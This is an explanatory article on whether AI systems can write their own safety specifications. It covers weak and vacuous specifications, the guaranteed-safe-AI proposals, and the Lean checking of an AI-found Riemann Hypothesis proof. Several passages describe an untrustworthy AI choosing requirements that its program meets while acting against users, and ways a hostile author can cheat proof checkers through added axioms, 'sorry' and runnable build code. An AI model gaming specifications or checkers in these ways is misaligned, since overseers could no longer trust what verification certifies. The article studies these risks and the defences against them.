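# Can AI systems write their own safety specifications and decide what must be proven?

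## What does a safety proof establish, and why does it matter who wrote the specification?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that an engineered system, such as a program or circuit, behaves as its designers require. The field took shape in the 1980s, and by 2000 engineers routinely used automated provers to check chip designs and critical software. Several AI safety researchers now want to extend the method to AI itself, so that nobody could run a powerful system without a proof that it stays within agreed limits. Such a proof starts from a written specification of those limits, and its guarantee is only as good as that specification. AI systems have recently become good at proving things, but whether they could also write the specification, and whether anyone should rely on what they write, are separate questions.

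### Proofs, checkers and assumptions

A *specification* states precisely, in a formal language, what a system must or must not do. A formal language has fixed rules of grammar and meaning, as a programming language does, so a computer can work out what follows from a sentence in it. A single requirement in a specification, such as "never writes outside this memory region", is a *property*. A property that must hold in every state the system can reach is an *invariant*. A *safety specification* defines which behaviours or effects of a system are acceptable.

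A proof here is a sequence of logical steps showing, from a program's text, that the program has the specified properties on every input. Testing can reveal bugs, but there are usually too many possible inputs for it to show that none exist. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) cites a security flaw in the Bash shell, a basic component of Unix systems, that went undiscovered for 25 years.

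A *proof checker* is a conventional program that mechanically tests whether each step of a formal proof follows, and its small trusted core is called the *kernel*. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) explains that a proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the permitted length, so finding a valid proof means searching an enormous space. Recognising a valid proof takes a single pass through the text. The checker for Metamath, an established proof language, is about 300 lines of Python. If the checker is sound, a person can accept a proof without reading it or trusting whoever produced it.

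A checker certifies that a program meets its specification only if certain assumptions hold. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), a researcher's account of his own verification projects, gives an example. His group built GPUVerify, a tool that proves programs for graphics processors free of data races, errors in which two threads make conflicting use of the same memory. When he presented it, audiences often asked whether he could trust the compiler, the software that turns the source program into machine code. An undergraduate in the group then built a random tester, which found more than 50 bugs in compilers for OpenCL, one of the languages concerned. Even a flawless proof about the source program gives limited assurance about the compiled program, because the compiler may introduce errors.

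### A sorting function, specified badly and then well

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. She writes a one-line specification requiring that, for every input, the output is in ascending order, meaning that no number is smaller than the one before it.

A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies her specification. The empty list contains no numbers, so none is smaller than its predecessor. The condition therefore holds for every input, and any proof checker will accept the one-step proof. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 also satisfies the specification, and both proofs are valid.

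An obvious repair is to require that the output contain the same elements as the input, but a good deal hangs on what "the same elements" means. If it means that every number in either list occurs somewhere in the other, then for the input 3, 1, 3 the program may return 1, 3, or for that matter 1, 1, 1, 3. The programmer needs the words "equally often". Write *f*(*l*) for the output of the function *f* on the list *l*, and the specification becomes:

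For every list *l*, (a) *f*(*l*) is ascending, and (b) every number occurs in *f*(*l*) exactly as many times as it occurs in *l*.

Condition (b) requires the output to be a permutation of the input. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) defines a sorting algorithm by these two conditions, and its proofs have two parts, one for the permutation and one for the order.

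With (b) in place, the empty list is a correct output only when the input is empty. The only correct output for 3, 1, 3 is 1, 3, 3. Every list of numbers has exactly one output that meets both conditions, so any two programs that satisfy the specification return identical results, whatever method they use. The proof also takes more work, because the prover must now show that the program's method never loses or duplicates an element and that the elements end up in order.

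The programmer's first version was *too weak* because it accepted behaviour she wanted to rule out. A specification is *too strong* if it rejects behaviour it should allow. If she had formalised "ascending" as "each number is larger than the one before", the input 3, 1, 3 would have no acceptable output, so no program could satisfy both (a) and (b). A *vacuous* specification is satisfied for a trivial reason. Suppose she wants a guarantee only for lists of between 1 and 1,000 numbers but accidentally swaps the bounds, so that the guarantee covers lists with at least 1,000 numbers and at most 1. No such list exists, so every program passes, including one that returns garbage.

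A *faithful* specification allows exactly the behaviours its authors intended to allow. Whether (a) and (b) are faithful depends on what the programmer intended. A program that takes a century to sort fifty numbers satisfies both, so if she cared about speed, her specification is still too weak.

An impossible requirement is usually noticed because every proof attempt fails. A weak or vacuous specification is harder to notice because it makes the proof easier, and the checker accepts that proof just as it would for a good specification.

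The empty list has also satisfied a faulty specification in a real benchmark. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs, a task they named vericoding. One item, taken from an earlier benchmark, was meant to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. Its central condition was, in effect, that a number is in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. If the input contains 5 and the result is empty, then 5 is not in the result and does not occur once in it, so both halves of the condition are false and the "exactly when" holds. A model returned the empty list together with a valid proof. A comment in the task file gave an example in which a list of nine numbers should yield 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123, and running the program on that list would have revealed the fault immediately.

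To find out how common such cases were, Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen programs that had passed the proof checker from each combination of language and task source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. The sample was small, and language models had translated many of the specifications, so the percentages apply to this benchmark and not to specifications in general.

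### Choosing, formalising and proving

The question of whether an AI can write its own safety specification covers three tasks: choosing the properties the system must guarantee, formalising them by translating each intention from ordinary language into a formal specification, and proving that the system satisfies that specification.

The examples above went wrong in different places. The programmer who wrote only "ascending order" formalised that property correctly but chose too few properties. Whoever wrote the benchmark item chose the right properties, intending to keep every number, remove repeats and put the rest in order, but the formula did not express them. The checker would have rejected any mistake in a proof. No comparable check exists for the choice of properties or their formalisation, because these must be compared with an intention, which exists only in somebody's head or in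 prose.

A slightly larger example shows how easily a specification can omit something necessary. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) discusses an exercise that asks for a program that sorts only the elements at every third position of a list (0, 3, 6 and so on) and leaves the rest in place. A faithful specification needs three properties: the output is a permutation of the input, the elements at the other positions do not move, and the elements at every third position are in ascending order. If the specification omits the second property, a program that sorts the entire list will pass. The two remaining properties look reasonable, and a reader who had not just seen the exercise might well approve them.

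Success at one of the tasks is therefore weak evidence of success at the others. An AI system that proves difficult theorems may still overlook a property that any user would have demanded.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most developed proposal for applying all this to AI is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. The paper defines *guaranteed safe AI* as a family of approaches that use a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to seek quantitative safety guarantees.

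A *world model* is a mathematical description of the environment, used to predict the effects of a system's outputs. The sorting function hardly needed one because its specification related an output to an input, but a requirement that nobody come to harm concerns what happens after the output leaves the machine. The safety specification states which predicted effects are acceptable, and the verifier guarantees that the AI system meets that specification relative to the world model. The strongest guarantee is a formal proof. Weaker ones put an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or give an estimate that becomes reliable as computation increases.

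One of the paper's examples is a system that screens requests for synthetic DNA. The safety specification requires it to reject any sequence that could help produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and the verifier has to show that the risk from an accepted sequence stays below a set bound. If the world model is wrong about a molecule, the system can accept a dangerous sequence even though the proof is valid.

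Dalrymple and colleagues account for errors in the world model with a calculation. Suppose the specification covers *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably satisfies the specification in the model should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For an error rate of one in ten thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 90%.

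The paper ranks ways of obtaining a safety specification by how much safety each would provide if carried out successfully.

| Level | Source and content of the safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | No safety specification |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by intuition and preference |
| 2 | A text in natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
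| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with uninterpreted neural networks standing in for some human concepts |
| 5 | Specifications composed of parts that AI synthesised, every one of them audited by humans |
| 6 | Hand-written specifications of comprehensive properties that take substantial effort to express |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

Level 5 is the first level at which AI writes the specification. It ranks above the hand-written specifications of level 3 and below those of level 6 because the ladder is ordered by how much protection a successful specification would give. A level 3 specification, however well written, covers only the few properties that were easy to write down. AI can draft many more parts than people would have the patience to write, and people can audit each part, which they cannot do with the neural networks of level 4. A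 level 6 specification, if it succeeds, is comprehensive. A plausible reason for ranking it above level 5 is that auditors can judge whether each part is right but will find it much harder to notice a requirement that is missing from all of them, whereas anyone who writes a comprehensive specification by hand has had to go through the whole subject.

The condition "if carried out successfully" matters because the ladder does not include an estimate of how likely anyone is to reach a given level. A comprehensive hand-written specification provides no protection if nobody finishes it.

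### Why nearly right may not be enough

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that even a small gap in a specification can be a problem because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Concepts such as harm are hard to define, so people who write specifications use a proxy that is easier to state and measure. In ordinary situations, satisfying the proxy also addresses the real concern. But a system that searches for ways to satisfy the proxy may find some that don't address the concern, and the stronger the search, the more accurate the specification has to be.

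A human programmer given the one-line specification for the sorting function would write an ordinary sorting routine because she knows what sorting is for, so the gap in the specification would do no damage. A search for the easiest program that satisfies the same specification ends with one that always returns the empty list. The result depends on whether anything besides the specification guides the process towards the intended behaviour. Trivial solutions do not require ill will. In the vericoding experiments, the models received the formal specification without a natural-language description, and Bursuc and colleagues regard trivial solutions to weak specifications as correct answers to the task.

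Two features of the 2024 proposal weaken the argument but do not remove it. First, Dalrymple and colleagues require that it be possible to satisfy a safety specification completely, whereas a system that maximises an open-ended score always has a reason to push further. This helps against a system that would distort the world for one more point, but a specification can still be satisfied completely in the wrong way, as the empty list shows. Second, they discuss conservative specifications, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary for it. These rule out some harmless behaviour in exchange for a margin against unforeseen gaps. Goodhart's law is in any case not a special objection to formal proof, because most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should aim at and so face the same difficulty.

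### Who should write it

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the making of verified software into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge, creating the specification, generating code that meets it, and generating the proof. They assign the code and the proof to AI but want the specification to stay "in the hands of humans, but assisted by AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities or better). The AI's help is meant to ensure that nothing desirable is left out. They also forbid the AI to write the proof checker. Tegmark (2023) described the same arrangement in a short conference talk, *Provably Safe AI*, and Tegmark (2025) kept it in a later talk of the same title. The human writes the specification, the AI returns a program and a proof, and a small checker checks whether the proof holds.

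A valid proof is valid even if a hostile system produced it, so the AI's motives don't matter for that part of the work. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro think that proof could restrain machines more intelligent than people. The argument does not apply to the specification. Having people write it prevents an untrustworthy system from choosing requirements that its program meets while doing something its users would never accept. If the system wrote both the requirements and the proof, the checker would find no fault with such a program.

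A specification can be wrong even when experts write it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes the case of SPIR-V, an industry-standard intermediate language for graphics processors. Experts wrote its rules on control flow, the order in which parts of a program run, yet the rules were ambiguous and in places contradicted the designers' intentions. Researchers at Imperial College London and engineers at Google built a small formal model of the rules and compared it with the text of the standard, the test suites, the official validation tool and the engineers' judgement. The disagreements exposed faults in the tests, the tool and the standard, which has since adopted simpler rules. Formalising the rules people had written improved them, which is a reason to want machine help with specifications even for those who would never let machines take over writing them.

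The 2024 paper predicts that AI systems will have a wider role, suggesting new specifications, criticising proposed ones, and producing cases where two candidates differ. Take the two versions of "the same elements" from the sorting example, with and without "equally often". An AI could report that for the input 3, 1, 3, one version accepts the answer 1, 3 and the other rejects it. A person who cannot read either formula can still say whether 1, 3 should be accepted.

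A safety specification has to state how much risk is tolerable. Dalrymple and colleagues would not leave that decision to the AI or its developers, and hold that collective deliberation should ideally settle it. In other industries, a regulator can limit how many accidents of a given size are acceptable per year, and challenge the assumptions behind a company's claim to stay below that limit. A published safety specification would allow claims about an AI system's safety to be challenged in the same way.

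The two papers share authors, and their positions are closer than a contrast between "human-written" and "AI-written" specifications would suggest. Both leave the proving to machines and the final say on what counts as acceptable to people. The unsettled part is the work in between, turning a general wish into a complete list of properties and then into formulas. Tegmark and Omohundro picture a human writing the specification with an AI assistant, while at level 5 of the ladder an AI writes it and humans audit it.

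### Cheap proofs, human requirements

For most of the history of formal verification, this division of labour would have made little practical difference, because proofs took too much work. The seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler each took person-years of manual proof. The work required has fallen quickly. On one set of Dafny programs with given specifications, Bursuc and colleagues found that models could complete the verification for 68% of the programs in June 2024. About a year later, the best single model could do so for 89%, and all the models taken together for 96%. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, the frontier models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in late 2026 that several start-ups, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to verify the world's software with Lean, a language for machine-checked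 proofs. Clark Barrett of Stanford, a co-author of the 2024 paper, co-founded one of the start-ups. Metz adds that someone must first write the specifications.

Two further studies from 2026 also trace the difficulty to the specification. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested whether AI agents resolve real software issues better when they also work with specifications and proofs. Writing their own specification did not help the agents, but receiving a correct one raised the share of issues resolved from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the proof language. Part of the gain came from the specification's hint about where in the code to look, but after allowing for that, a correct specification still added 6.9 percentage points on average. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes a large collection of security software that AI agents wrote and proved, identifies a specification that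 departs from its published standard as the largest remaining risk. One such mismatch had caused a defect in the encoder for FrodoKEM, a cryptographic scheme. The paper proposes that people at standards bodies write formal specifications, to be published alongside the prose standards.

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) asked an AI agent to build an interpreter for RISC-V, an open standard that defines the basic instructions a processor can carry out. The interpreter is a program that imitates such a processor. For each of the 47 instructions covered, Fang and Xiong supplied a natural-language requirement quoted from the RISC-V manual. No human intervened after that. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, planned the work, wrote the program, the specifications and the proofs in the proof language Rocq, and repaired what the checker rejected. It finished within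 30 minutes and produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, which a translation tool turned into 2,848 lines of C++.

One instruction shows what the agent did with a requirement. JALR makes the processor jump to another place in the program. It takes an address from a register (a small storage cell inside the processor), adds an offset, sets the last bit of the sum to zero and continues from there, after storing a return address in another register. From the text of the requirement the agent derived four properties:

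- The chosen register receives the correct return address.
- The processor continues from the address that the formula gives.
- The last bit of that address is always zero.
- Memory, all other registers and the rest of the machine's state stay as they were.

The last property serves the same purpose as "equally often" did for the sorting function. Without it, an instruction that jumped correctly but corrupted an unrelated register would still meet the specification.

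The manual already described in prose what the processor should do. The agent chose how to break that prose into properties, formalised them and proved them, and nobody reviewed its choices. Fang and Xiong correctly argue that a faulty program cannot pass verification if it violates its specification, but the specification can contain the same fault as the program. The property about the jump address relies on the same helper functions as the program it checks. If the agent had misunderstood how to extend a 12-bit offset to the full width of a register, both the program and the property would have contained the mistake, and the proof would still have succeeded. The separate property about the last bit gives some independent protection, but none of the properties listed for JALR independently checks the offset.

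Fang and Xiong tested the finished interpreter. It passed 265 tests, and 12 hours of automated random testing with 98.2 million inputs produced no crashes or hangs. Random testing of this kind usually misses programs that run normally but return a wrong number. The 265 tests do compare results, but a language model wrote them as well as the specification, so both could contain the same misreading of the manual. The formal guarantee also depends on the translation from Rocq to C++ being correct, and it doesn't cover 88 lines of connecting code.

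All of this evidence is about software, and a kind that is well suited to specification. Specialists write a processor manual so that different manufacturers can build compatible machines from it, and it defines the effect of every instruction on a small, fully described state. An AI system that acts in the world has no such manual, and the difficulty of defining harm is enough on its own to prevent us from simply applying a result like this one to it.

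## Can people trust a proof that nobody can read?

Fang and Xiong's processor interpreter, with its specifications and proofs, came to fewer than 2,000 lines of Rocq, so a patient specialist could read all of it. A proof about a larger system may be thousands of times longer, and then the people who rely on it have only a proof checker's result as evidence that it is correct.

Mathematicians faced this problem before AI systems wrote proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that twelve referees said, after four years of review, that they were 99% sure the proof was correct, and that Hales ran a project from 2003 to 2014 to have a computer check it. Expert reading is the usual standard in mathematics, but it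 was not enough for a proof of this size.

### What a kernel does with a proof

According to Xataka, Lean divides the work between two parts. The elaborator is a large, extensible program that translates what a person or an AI has written, including abbreviations and automated steps, into a minimal formal language. The kernel is much smaller and checks only the translation.

In the minimal language, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that takes a proof of P and produces a proof of Q. Suppose the library already contains the theorem that every multiple of 4 is even. The kernel treats this theorem as a function with two inputs, a number *n* and a proof that *n* is a multiple of 4. Its output is a proof that *n* is even. To prove that 12 is even, the author supplies the number 12 and a proof that 12 is a multiple of 4. The kernel then proceeds as follows:

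1. It looks up the theorem and puts 12 in place of *n*, so the second input now has to be a proof that 12 is a multiple of 4.
2. It works out what the author's second input actually proves. This may involve smaller proofs inside it, which the kernel treats in the same way, or a calculation such as 4 × 3 = 12.
3. It compares the two. If the author supplied a proof that 16 is a multiple of 4, they differ, and the kernel rejects the whole proof.
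4. If they agree, it concludes that the expression proves "12 is even" and compares this with the theorem the author announced. If these also agree, it stores the theorem for use in later proofs.

A proof of millions of lines consists of steps like these. The kernel makes the same comparisons no matter who wrote the proof, so a dishonest author can only submit a different expression for it to check. Checking a proof also takes much less work than finding one. If a proof has a hundred steps, with ten plausible ways to continue at each, the author has to search among 10^100 candidates, while the kernel checks only the one submitted.

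The guaranteed safe AI proposal relies on this difference. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by level, as they do safety specifications. At level 9, the verifier produces a *sound* bound on the probability that the system violates its specification, so the true probability is never higher than the bound, provided the world model is right. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for humans to read. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people can rely on a proof checker without following the proofs it accepts. A readable proof would still be useful, because a reader could see which assumptions it depends on and might notice a doubtful one.

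### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a complex number *s* with real part greater than 1, ζ(*s*) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and the function extends in a standard way to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed.

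Alpöge published a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. The proof is a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The work began in earnest on 6 October and ended on 16 November. Alpöge said that Claude's mathematical ability far exceeded his own in the final stage, and he acknowledged that the proof used methods outside his field that he did not fully understand. Nobody, including Alpöge, had followed the whole proof and could vouch for it on that basis.

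A day later, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean, announced that they had verified the proof. Their joint statement, quoted in Mint (2026), certifies "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. Xataka reports that eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean": whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. A proof can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the checks need separate treatment.

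Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules without an error, and dozens of other people compiled them and obtained the same proof file. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the file is more than 61.5 billion bytes. A rebuild at MIT, on a machine with no network connection, reproduced it byte for byte. All these people were therefore examining the same proof, and it did not depend on anything the code fetched during the build.

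Compiling a Lean proof is not enough to verify it if the author might be hostile, because the source file can contain programs that run during compilation and could interfere with the checking. The kernel checks an expression the same way regardless of who wrote it, but not everything around it is protected in this way. In a Lean community (2025) discussion of how to check proofs from untrusted authors, Violeta Hernández recalled that someone had once proposed a blockchain system for verified Lean proofs, and that members had immediately found many ways to cheat it. The verifiers of the Riemann proof therefore also exported it to an inert file, which keeps the translated proof but leaves out the author's runnable code, and ran checkers on that file.

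**Replay.** Several checkers went through the steps of the proof again, independently of the original compilation.

| Checker | What it checked | Result by 22 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Each module, then the full export | Accepted every module; the full export was still running |
| nanoda | Full export | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | Full export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
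| con-ron | Exported proof | Accepted |
| lean4lean | Each module | Accepted all of them, five only after Sutherland raised a limit on computation steps |

It took con-leche just over three minutes to check what had taken a mathematician and an AI model six weeks to find.

People use several checkers because a kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. Xataka notes that Lean's kernel has occasionally been wrong. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* responds to the worry that having one computer check another's work is circular by noting that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Lean (2026) lists the reference kernel in C++, nanoda in Rust and lean4lean in Lean itself, and invites anyone to submit another, because a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that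 neither would reveal alone.

Separate versions protect against programming mistakes, but they all implement the same logic. If that logic contained a contradiction, every faithful version would accept false theorems. For this problem, the joint statement cites con-leche and con-ron, two checkers with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Those correctness proofs must rest on their own assumptions, since no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Even so, an error would now have to get past programs with different code, two of which come with correctness proofs.

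An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof, and Lean lets authors add new ones. An author could declare the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof because the statement follows from itself. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the remedy, a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Mathlib uses three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one lets an element be chosen from any non-empty collection, and one concerns grouping equivalent objects. Sutherland found that the five main theorems in Alpöge's library depend on these three and no others.

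The same command detects two shortcuts that noze warns about. Lean authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or hand a calculation to the compiler instead of the kernel, which makes the result only as reliable as the compiler. Both shortcuts add an entry to the list of axioms. Detecting them is important in a library of 17 million lines, where a single "sorry" in an obscure lemma would undermine everything that depends on it and readers would be unlikely to find it.

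The formal statement has to be compared with the intended one, because a valid proof from standard axioms can still prove the wrong thing. Suppose a file defines a function called "zeta" that equals 1 everywhere. This function has no zeros, so it is vacuously true that all its zeros have real part 1/2, and the kernel will accept a very short proof. The theorem would look right to anyone who did not inspect the definition.

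The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, makes a tool called comparator that guards against this. A person gives it a trusted file with the target statement and an untrusted file with the proof. Comparator checks that the proved theorem matches the target, including the definitions the target depends on. Anthropic called comparator the standard validation tool in August 2026, when it published an earlier result about the zeta function. Xataka reports that comparator confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland used a comparison function in con-leche to confirm all five main theorems. He also checked whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a useful test because a mistake in the definition would tend to block such derivations.

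Some of the five theorems concern the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the conjecture to relatives of the zeta function. According to menow.fr, the verified theorems cover only one family, the Dirichlet L-functions, and it would be excessive to present them as settling every version of the hypothesis. The kernel had checked the formulas, but people still had to read them to learn which cases they covered.

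### What mathematicians still want

These checks leave very little room for error. Sutherland told Scientific American, as Xataka reports, that the probability of something being wrong is roughly zero. None of the reported objections points to an error in the proof. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human yet understands it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that an AI had produced it. The Association for Human Mathematics protested against presenting such work as an advance in mathematics.

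The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules predate AI and that any award will come only after formal verification is complete, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the rules also require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A computer check alone cannot provide that acceptance.

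On 25 November researchers at Anthropic released a 76,000-line version of the proof, less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written guides to the argument, but as of December 2026 no journal had yet published a complete human-readable account. Still, a computer could check the proof from the first day, which is all that Dalrymple and colleagues ask of a formal proof. Mathematicians understandably want a readable version because they hope to reuse the ideas, but someone who only needs to know whether a system meets its specification can do without one.

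### A statement that people had already written

The comparison worked because a trusted statement already existed. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they formalised the theory of the zeta function for Mathlib, including a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Their paper appeared the year before the proof, which neither of them wrote.

Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, but people still had to make a small decision to formalise it. The definition requires that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Most textbooks leave out the condition *s* ≠ 1. Mathlib includes it because every function in Lean must have a value for every input. Mathlib therefore gives ζ a value at 1, where the mathematical function has none, and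 the definition excludes that point.

A number theorist can compare this line with a textbook in a few minutes. The line also depends on Mathlib's definition of ζ, which takes more effort to read, but people have tested that definition by using it. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would probably have been impossible with a badly wrong definition. Mathematicians have also studied the conjecture itself for more than 160 years, working out its consequences and finding other ways to state it.

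A new safety specification has none of this support. For example, the specification for a system that screens requests for synthetic DNA must define which sequences could help to produce a pathogen, and no textbook gives a definitive answer. If an AI wrote that specification along with the proof, comparator would have no trusted file to work from. The five checkers would be as reliable as they were for the Riemann Hypothesis, but they could all accept a proof of a theorem that permits something dangerous. The evidence here also comes from pure mathematics, and no equivalent of Mathlib provides agreed definitions of people and physical consequences.

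Developers could copy part of the arrangement by having people who take no part in the proof write the specification, and by publishing it before any system tries to meet it. Other researchers could then try to derive expected consequences from it, as number theorists did with the zeta function. In the Lean community's discussion, one participant asked members to think seriously about how to specify target theorems, so that they could tell when a human or an AI had really proved them. A long specification would still be long, and checking whether a new one is faithful would still require separate methods.

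### Code outside the proof

Unlike a theorem in number theory, a verified program has to run, and its proof assumes that the compiler and other software work correctly.

An experiment with zlib, a widely used data compression library, shows how this can matter. Ten autonomous AI agents had built and verified lean-zip, an implementation of zlib in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, returns the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes an attempt to break lean-zip by *fuzzing*, or automated random testing.

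*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which a Claude agent searched a verified program for bugs. The theorems and documentation were removed first so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 executions, it found no memory errors in the verified code, a strong result for a kind of software in which such errors have been common for decades. It found two bugs outside the verified code.

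The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requests an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. The computer stores this sum in 64 bits, so a total of 2^64 or more wraps round to zero and counts up from there. If *n* is 2^64 − 1, the sum should be 2^64 + 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program then tries to read up to *n* bytes into that space and overwrites whatever lies beyond it. This is a buffer overflow, which attackers often exploit to take control of a program. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger it, because the file's header falsely gave the size of the compressed data as 2^64 − 1 bytes.

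The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to the latest test version of April 2026, and a fix was pending when the post appeared. No proof about lean-zip could have revealed it, since those proofs assume that the runtime works. The fault gives little reason to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis proof, because nanoda, a Rust program that does not use Lean's runtime, also accepted it. People can check a proof on several unrelated systems and compare the results, but a deployed program usually runs on only one, and a fault in that system affects the program regardless of what was proven about it.

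The other bug was in lean-zip's own code for reading ZIP archives. The code requested as much memory as the header specified without comparing that size with the size of the file, so a tiny file whose header listed a size of several exabytes crashed the program. The theorem about compression and decompression does not apply to such a file, because lean-zip's compressor did not produce it, and the archive reader had no theorems of its own. The standard unzip program compares the two sizes before it reserves memory. A proof could have guaranteed that lean-zip does the same, but someone would first have had to think of that requirement and write it down.

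## How well can AI turn a stated intention into a formal specification?

Often somebody has already said in ordinary words what a program should do, and only the translation into a formal language remains. This is easier than finding a requirement that nobody has stated, such as the one that lean-zip's archive reader lacked. It is also easier to measure, because researchers can compare the specification with the original wording. Even so, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that most benchmarks for verified code supply the formal specification and test only the later stages.

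### What counts as a correct translation

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, state the goal as an equation. Let Beh(*R*) be the set of behaviours that the requirement *R* allows, and Beh(*S*) the set that the specification *S* allows. For a simple program, a behaviour is an input together with the output the program returns. The specification is faithful if

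Beh(*S*) = Beh(*R*).

A specification is too weak if it allows a behaviour outside Beh(*R*) and too strong if it excludes one inside. It can be both. For example, a sorting specification that only requires each number to be larger than the one before would accept an empty list as the output for any input, but reject 1, 3, 3, which is correctly sorted.

A requirement written in prose can often be read in more than one way. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person expects [1, 2, 3, 4], while another expects [1, 3, 4], with every copy of the repeated number removed. A model can formalise one reading perfectly and still fail a user who meant the other. The studies below largely avoid this problem by using programming exercises with fairly detailed descriptions, so their scores apply to requests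 that are already worded with some care.

### How researchers score a specification

Since no program can compute Beh(*R*) from prose, every study relies on a substitute.

The easiest check to run is *type-checking*. The compiler for the formal language checks that the specification is grammatical and that its parts fit together, for example that it never adds a number to a list. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in four set-ups on 350 Lean tasks from two benchmarks, *VERINA* (2025) and *CLEVER* (2025). On the 189 VERINA tasks, between 85% and 96% of attempts produced a specification that type-checked, depending on the set-up. These figures don't measure whether the specifications had the right meaning, since the programmer's one-line specification for sorting would type-check too.

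A stricter measure is whether a verifier can prove that a program meets the specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that Java code can pass this check even if the specification is meaningless or covers very little of what the code does. VeriAct, a 2026 system that *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) cites, is therefore meant to go "beyond verifiability" and produce specifications that are correct and complete.

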